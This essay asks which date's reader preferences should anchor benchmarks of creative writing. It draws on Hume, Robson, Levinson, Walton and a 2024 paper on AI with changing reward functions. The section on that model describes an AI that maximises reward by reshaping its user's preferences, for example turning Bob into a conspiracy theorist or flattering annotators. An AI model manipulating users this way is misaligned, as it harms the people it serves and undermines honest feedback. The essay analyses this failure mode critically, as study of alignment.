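An experiment could separate the causes more cleanly. Researchers could randomly assign readers to a month of AI stories or a month of human ones, and tell half of each group which devices are typical of AI. Everyone would then pick a favorite from each saved pair. If reading AI stories makes the devices less appealing even to readers who weren't told about them, people are tired of the devices. If only the informed readers turn against the devices, the cause is that the devices signal AI writing. If the uninformed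 readers of AI stories like the devices more than before, that is evidence for lock-in.

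## Arguments for fixing the standard and for following it

An experiment that showed why readers' preferences had changed would not show whether a benchmark should use the old preferences or the new ones. The choice matters less under level drift, which Chen and colleagues found on Arena in 2024, because the old and new standards pick the same winner. When the order changes, someone has to choose which date's standard to use.

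Suppose readers in 1890, 1930 and 2020 compare the same two poems on one subject, an ornate one from 1890 and a plain one. In 1890, 70% choose the ornate poem. By 1930 people make fun of its style, and only 25% choose it. By 2020 the style has come back into fashion, and 60% choose it.

### Hume's true judges

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), defended a standard that outlasts fashion. His argument goes roughly as follows:

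1. Beauty is a feeling in the person who reads or looks, so a liking can't be false in the way that a belief about the world can.
2. People still treat some likings as mistakes. Hume thought it absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton.
3. Some qualities tend to please because of how human minds work. Critics discover them by observing what has pleased people in many countries and ages.
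4. A person may fail to respond to these qualities because something interferes, as a fever spoils the sense of taste. Readers may be inattentive or inexperienced, or they may dislike the author.
5. The best judges are the people without such defects. They have good sense and fine perception, have practised, have compared many works, and have put prejudice aside. Their "joint verdict" is the standard of taste.

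The third step is the hardest to establish, and Hume supports it with works that have survived. Envy, fashion and the authority of a famous name vary from place to place, so admiration that depends on them should fade. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and Hume's contemporaries in Paris and London still admired him. But Hume's examples also show how easily a fashion can look permanent. He thought Joseph Addison was as obviously superior to John Bunyan as Milton was to Ogilby, and few critics would agree now.

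Hume offers a way to test a judge's perception. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather thong. A benchmark's makers could do something similar by planting a faulty line in a poem and seeing which judges notice. That would identify attentive judges, though judges who notice the fault may still disagree about how much it matters.

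*The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume’s Standard of Taste* distinguishes two standards in Hume's essay, the general rules of art and the judges' joint verdict. A rubric and an expert panel are rough modern counterparts. Hume also says that judges should read an important work more than once, a condition that many preference datasets ignore. He describes a florid beauty that pleases at first but "soon palls upon the taste". The flashy images that critics complain about in AI fiction may be of this kind. If so, stories that rely on them should get lower scores when the same raters judge them again a week later.

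However, Hume's standard would not settle the contest between the two poems. He thinks nobody is at fault for differences in taste that come from temperament or age, such as preferring Ovid at twenty and Horace at forty, or preferring ornament to simplicity. His judges could decide whether the ornate poem is good of its kind and whether people in 1930 mocked it out of prejudice. But if good judges still disagreed about ornate and plain verse, he would say no standard could decide between them.

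Hume makes a similar allowance for unfamiliar customs, but not for a poet who describes vice without disapproving of it. His argument does not support a benchmark that freezes all the preferences of a past year, because that would also freeze what readers tolerated then.

### The test of time

In *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time*, Robson treats the test of time as a test of judgements. The judgement that a work is excellent passes only if suitable critics in different periods have supported it and have interpreted the work in much the same way. Robson discusses only works on which the consensus has lasted for well over a century.

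The ornate poem fails the test, because the critics of 1930 broke the consensus. Robson argues that nothing interesting follows from such a failure. Some works never reach later critics because all the copies are lost, and critics have systematically underrated others because of the artist's sex, race or class. So failing the test can't support an unfavourable verdict on a work, though passing it can support a favourable one.

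No one can run the test on new work either. If the consensus has to last a century, a story a model wrote in 2024 can't pass before 2124. Benchmark makers could choose judges who appreciate works that have passed, but they would have to assume that these judges are also good at recognising new kinds of merit.

Long admiration is also weaker evidence if each generation learned it from the one before. Teachers assign Homer partly because their own teachers did. Hume observed that each convert to a great poet makes further converts, and the same process could keep an inferior poet famous. *Does “Great” Art Exist?* (Zahrádka, 2014), a critique of the artistic canon, describes how some theorists infer from the survival of great works that their value is objective. Survival would support that conclusion better if different groups of readers had come to admire the same works independently.

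Robson also points out that the test of time conflicts with a view associated with Kant, that nobody can properly judge a work beautiful just because other people say so. The test relies on what past critics said, so Robson thinks one can't accept both, and he rejects the Kantian view. A benchmark score also summarizes other people's verdicts. If the Kantian view is right, a high score isn't grounds for judging a story good, but it can still give someone a reason to read it, which is mostly what a buyer comparing writing assistants needs.

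### Why care what the best judges like?

Suppose ideal judges exist and prefer a plain poem to an ornate one. A reader who enjoys the ornate one may reasonably ask why she should care what they prefer. In a 2002 paper, the philosopher Jerrold Levinson called this the "real problem" with Hume's standard.

Levinson's answer begins with masterpieces, works whose appeal across ages and cultures shows that they can give unusually rewarding experiences. People who fully appreciate these works have shown that they can recognise this capacity. If they recommend another work, it probably has the same capacity, so a reader who learns to appreciate it can expect to get more from it than from what she enjoys now. Because she wants rewarding experiences, she has a reason to follow their recommendations. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume’s Standard of Taste* builds on Levinson's work and treats the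 standard as a way to predict which works will give us the most pleasure.

This answer depends on whether she can learn to appreciate the work and whether that is worth the effort. Someone choosing a verse for a birthday card has little reason to study poetry first. For a reader with more time, the ornate poem's history also makes the advice less certain, because judges trained in 1930 and in 2020 might recommend different poems. She would need to know which group better predicts what she will later enjoy.

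Researchers could test this by randomly assigning readers to spend three months on poems that experts recommend or on poems that win popular votes, and having everyone rate poems of both kinds before and after. If readers simply come to like whatever they have been reading, each group will rate its own kind of poem more highly than before. Levinson's answer predicts that readers of the experts' choices will end up with more rewarding experiences than the other group.

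Levinson later raised a problem for the idea that everyone should try to become an ideal critic: people who succeeded might lose what is distinctive about their own taste. *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* (Riggle 2013) argues that Levinson's solutions fail and that the problem may not be genuine. A related worry applies with more force to AI. A widely used model that learned from one panel of excellent judges could make many people's reading more alike, even if every poem it wrote was good.

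### Judging a work as the right kind of thing

The readers of 1930 may also have misjudged what kind of poem they were reading. Walton argues in *Categories of Art* (1970) that the qualities a work seems to have depend on the category in which someone perceives it. Within a category, some features are standard, some are variable, and some count against a work belonging to it. Flatness is standard in paintings, for example, so viewers take it for granted and attend to the colours and shapes, which vary.

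Walton's best-known example, quoted in Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression* (2020), imagines a society that makes "guernicas", works with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but with surfaces moulded into different kinds of relief. Picasso's picture would be a perfectly flat guernica there. It seems violent and dynamic to us, but Walton suggests that it might seem cold or lifeless to people in that society, because they would take the figures for granted and notice the flatness.

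If every category were equally good, both descriptions would be correct. Walton argues that some categories are correct for a given work. A category is more likely to be correct if the work has many of its standard features, if the work is better or more interesting when perceived in it, if the artist intended people to perceive the work that way, and if the category was well established in the artist's society. On these grounds, *Guernica* is correctly perceived as a painting, and anyone who calls it lifeless because it is flat is mistaken.

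Walton's theory was mainly about visual art and music, but *Aesthetic Properties*, a 2020 restatement, largely accepts extending it to literature. A reader can experience a text as a lyric poem or a detective story, and then its features seem standard or unusual for that kind of work. People usually acquire this ability through exposure and then use it without thinking. They don't need to know any art history to perceive a work correctly, though history can help them check whether they have.

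In 1890, elaborate diction was standard in much of the verse the ornate poem's readers knew, so they could attend to how well the poet used it. Readers in 1930 were used to plainer verse, and may have noticed the diction itself and found it pompous. Walton's considerations favour perceiving the poem as readers did in 1890, so readers in 1930 may have been wrong to call it pompous. If so, the revival may have happened because people had learned to read such poems again.

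Present-day judges can apply a past standard correctly or incorrectly. Accepting the standard of 1890 doesn't require accepting every opinion from 1890, because a reader then could still be wrong about whether a particular ornate poem was graceful or clumsy. Hume made a related point when he wrote that a critic of a speech from another age must imagine being in its original audience.

But Walton's theory concerns the qualities a work has, and two people can agree about those and still prefer different works. A reader may correctly perceive the ornate poem as graceful and prefer the plain one anyway. To find out whether a reader misread the poems or just has a different preference, researchers could ask readers to describe both poems before choosing between them. If a reader's descriptions match those of people who know each style well, misreading probably doesn't explain the choice.

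Aesthetics Today's *Are there correct categories for perception of art?* (2014) questions whether perceiving a work in a "correct" category makes judgements objective. Walton's four considerations can conflict, for example when a poem is more enjoyable as a parody than as the sincere elegy its author intended. But the objection has less force in clear cases, since hardly anyone would defend judging *Guernica* as a relief.

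The right category for a piece of AI writing is often unclear, because it is hard to say what a language model intended or which society's categories apply. Ending on an empty chair, for example, may be striking if the piece is judged as a short story but standard if it is judged as an AI story. A benchmark's makers can reduce this uncertainty by naming a category in the prompt, such as "a ghost story in the Victorian manner", and giving the judges the same description.

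### Serving present users

A company that sells a writing assistant might argue that it should give its current customers the poems they like. By this argument, it should have offered plain verse in 1930 and ornate verse in 2020, whatever Hume's judges or the readers of 1890 would have thought. The argument is strong for ordinary purchases because it leaves people free to decide what they enjoy, and the company can observe their choices instead of guessing what an ideal critic would choose.

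But a person can want different things at different times. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The rule "do what the user wants" doesn't determine which request the assistant should follow.

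The argument is weakest if the product created the preference. Suppose ornate verse came back because a popular assistant wrote it by default and people got used to it. Even if the 60% who choose the ornate poem in 2020 sincerely enjoy it, their enjoyment can't by itself justify the earlier decision to make ornate verse the default, because they might have come to enjoy another style just as much. The picture-guessing experiment by Yakura and colleagues makes some influence of this kind plausible.

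### A model of changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues study this problem with a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an AI that takes actions, changes the state of the world, and receives rewards from a fixed formula. A DR-MDP lets the actions change the person who gives the rewards as well. Its two main parts are

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

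Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $a_t$ is the AI's action, and $\theta_t$ is the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The first expression gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person. The second is the reward for a step, as someone in cognitive state $\theta$ would judge it.

If one policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach, the AI should follow it. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous, and someone has to decide whose judgement counts.

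In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes the theories at first and gives them a reward of −100, but after one exposure he becomes a conspiracy theorist and gives them +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, three steps of conspiracy theories add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An AI that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans at least three steps ahead.

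Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for such an AI. Each differs in whose preferences it counts, and each has a drawback.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to being changed |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences or make the person unhappy later |
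| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with influence on them forbidden | May leave the AI with almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the current step, ignoring the future | Still rewards quick influence, and makes the AI less capable |
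| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose the set, and pursuing it can lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could reach, none of which may rate the AI as worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

The initial reward objective resembles a score against a fixed standard, and real-time reward resembles a score against the current one. Hume's judges would be one source of a privileged reward. Son and colleagues place their own training method, which discounts older preferences, close to two of these objectives. The method privileges preferences that are current during training, but people who use the model after its release get one fitted to past preferences.

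Fixing the initial preferences doesn't reliably prevent an AI from influencing a person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into a poet's life. He finds that he dislikes it, and he loses 10 points at every step by his new preferences. The AI keeps encouraging him because it still scores his life by the old ambition.

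Changing how far ahead the AI plans doesn't solve the problem either. An AI that looks only one step ahead won't convert Bob, but it may choose clickbait, which gets attention immediately and loses users' trust later. Planning further ahead takes that loss into account, and Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored it. But a longer horizon also makes slow influence worthwhile. They prove that, in a simple class of cases with one irreversible change of preferences, an AI with a long enough horizon will always cause the change if the person's average reward after it is higher than the best average without it.

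All these examples are artificial, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often real products fail in these ways. Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary training on human preferences resembles the final reward objective, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, by which time it may have flattered or persuaded them. That comparison is approximate. The examples also concern one person, though the paper suggests the model could describe the changing preferences of a whole society.

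You can't tell from the numbers alone whether an influence is bad. Suppose the AI shows Bob difficult ornate poems, which he dislikes at first and then loves. The arithmetic could be the same as with the conspiracy theories, but many people would call this an education. Hume's judges also acquired their taste through practice, so a preference isn't worthless just because something changed it. It matters whether Bob knew what the AI was doing, agreed to it, and could have stopped. The model can't directly represent his wishes about being changed, but researchers can ask people about theirs.

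ParetoUD would rule out the poetry course if it is worse than nothing by Bob's original preferences. It would still allow improvements that both the earlier and the later Bob accept, such as correcting a misprint in a poem he already likes. In creative work, these will mostly be improvements to aspects of craft that people can check.

### Which standard for which purpose

A machine that kept writing the same ornate verse would score 70% against plain verse in every year if it were judged by the fixed standard of 1890. Developers need a score like this to find out whether their system has changed, and they can fix the standard at any well-recorded date.

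Developers who want to know whether a system has improved need to choose the date of the standard carefully. Suppose the system switched from ornate to plain verse. By the standard of 1890, its score against the other style would fall from 70% to 30%. By the standard of 1930, it would rise from 25% to 75%. Developers should therefore name the date before they see the results and give a reason for it, for example that they set out to meet that year's standard.

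A publisher choosing a machine in 1930 needs the score from 1930, preferably given by people like its own readers. A score by the current standard is right for this purpose, even if critics later decide those readers were mistaken, because the publisher has to sell the poems then.

If the product may have shaped its users' taste, the publisher also needs to know how other people judge it. The company could give a random group of its customers a different assistant for a few months and then have everyone judge the same poems. Suppose 60% of the regular users choose the ornate poem, compared with 40% of the comparison group. The 20-point gap probably reflects what each group had been reading. The publisher could still sell ornate verse to the regular users, but it shouldn't expect the same success with new ones.

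For other purposes, no single date is right. A literary historian wants all three of the poem's scores, not their average. The developers of a general-purpose model also have to serve readers with different tastes. They can declare several standards and report a score for each, along with its date, judges and kind of work.

Companies should publish their list of standards in advance. If a company could choose among three independent standards after seeing the results, and each had an even chance of showing an improvement, it could announce progress $1 - 0.5^3 = 87.5\%$ of the time.

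An evaluator can declare several standards and still give some verdicts less weight than others. Hume's argument gives a reason to discount a judge who never finished the poem or who disliked its author, and Walton's gives a reason to discount one who took an ode for a failed news report. Neither gives a reason to discount a careful reader who understands two poems but disagrees with other judges about which is better.

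A leaderboard can print three scores, but a trained model can't give three answers as easily, because it has to write each poem in some style. It can follow a style or period that the user names. Otherwise, current taste is a sensible default, but always using one style could help create the preference that later seems to justify it. The model could sometimes write an ornate version and a plain one and let the reader choose. In 2020 that would serve the 40% who prefer plain verse as well as the 60% who don't, and both groups would keep reading more than one style.
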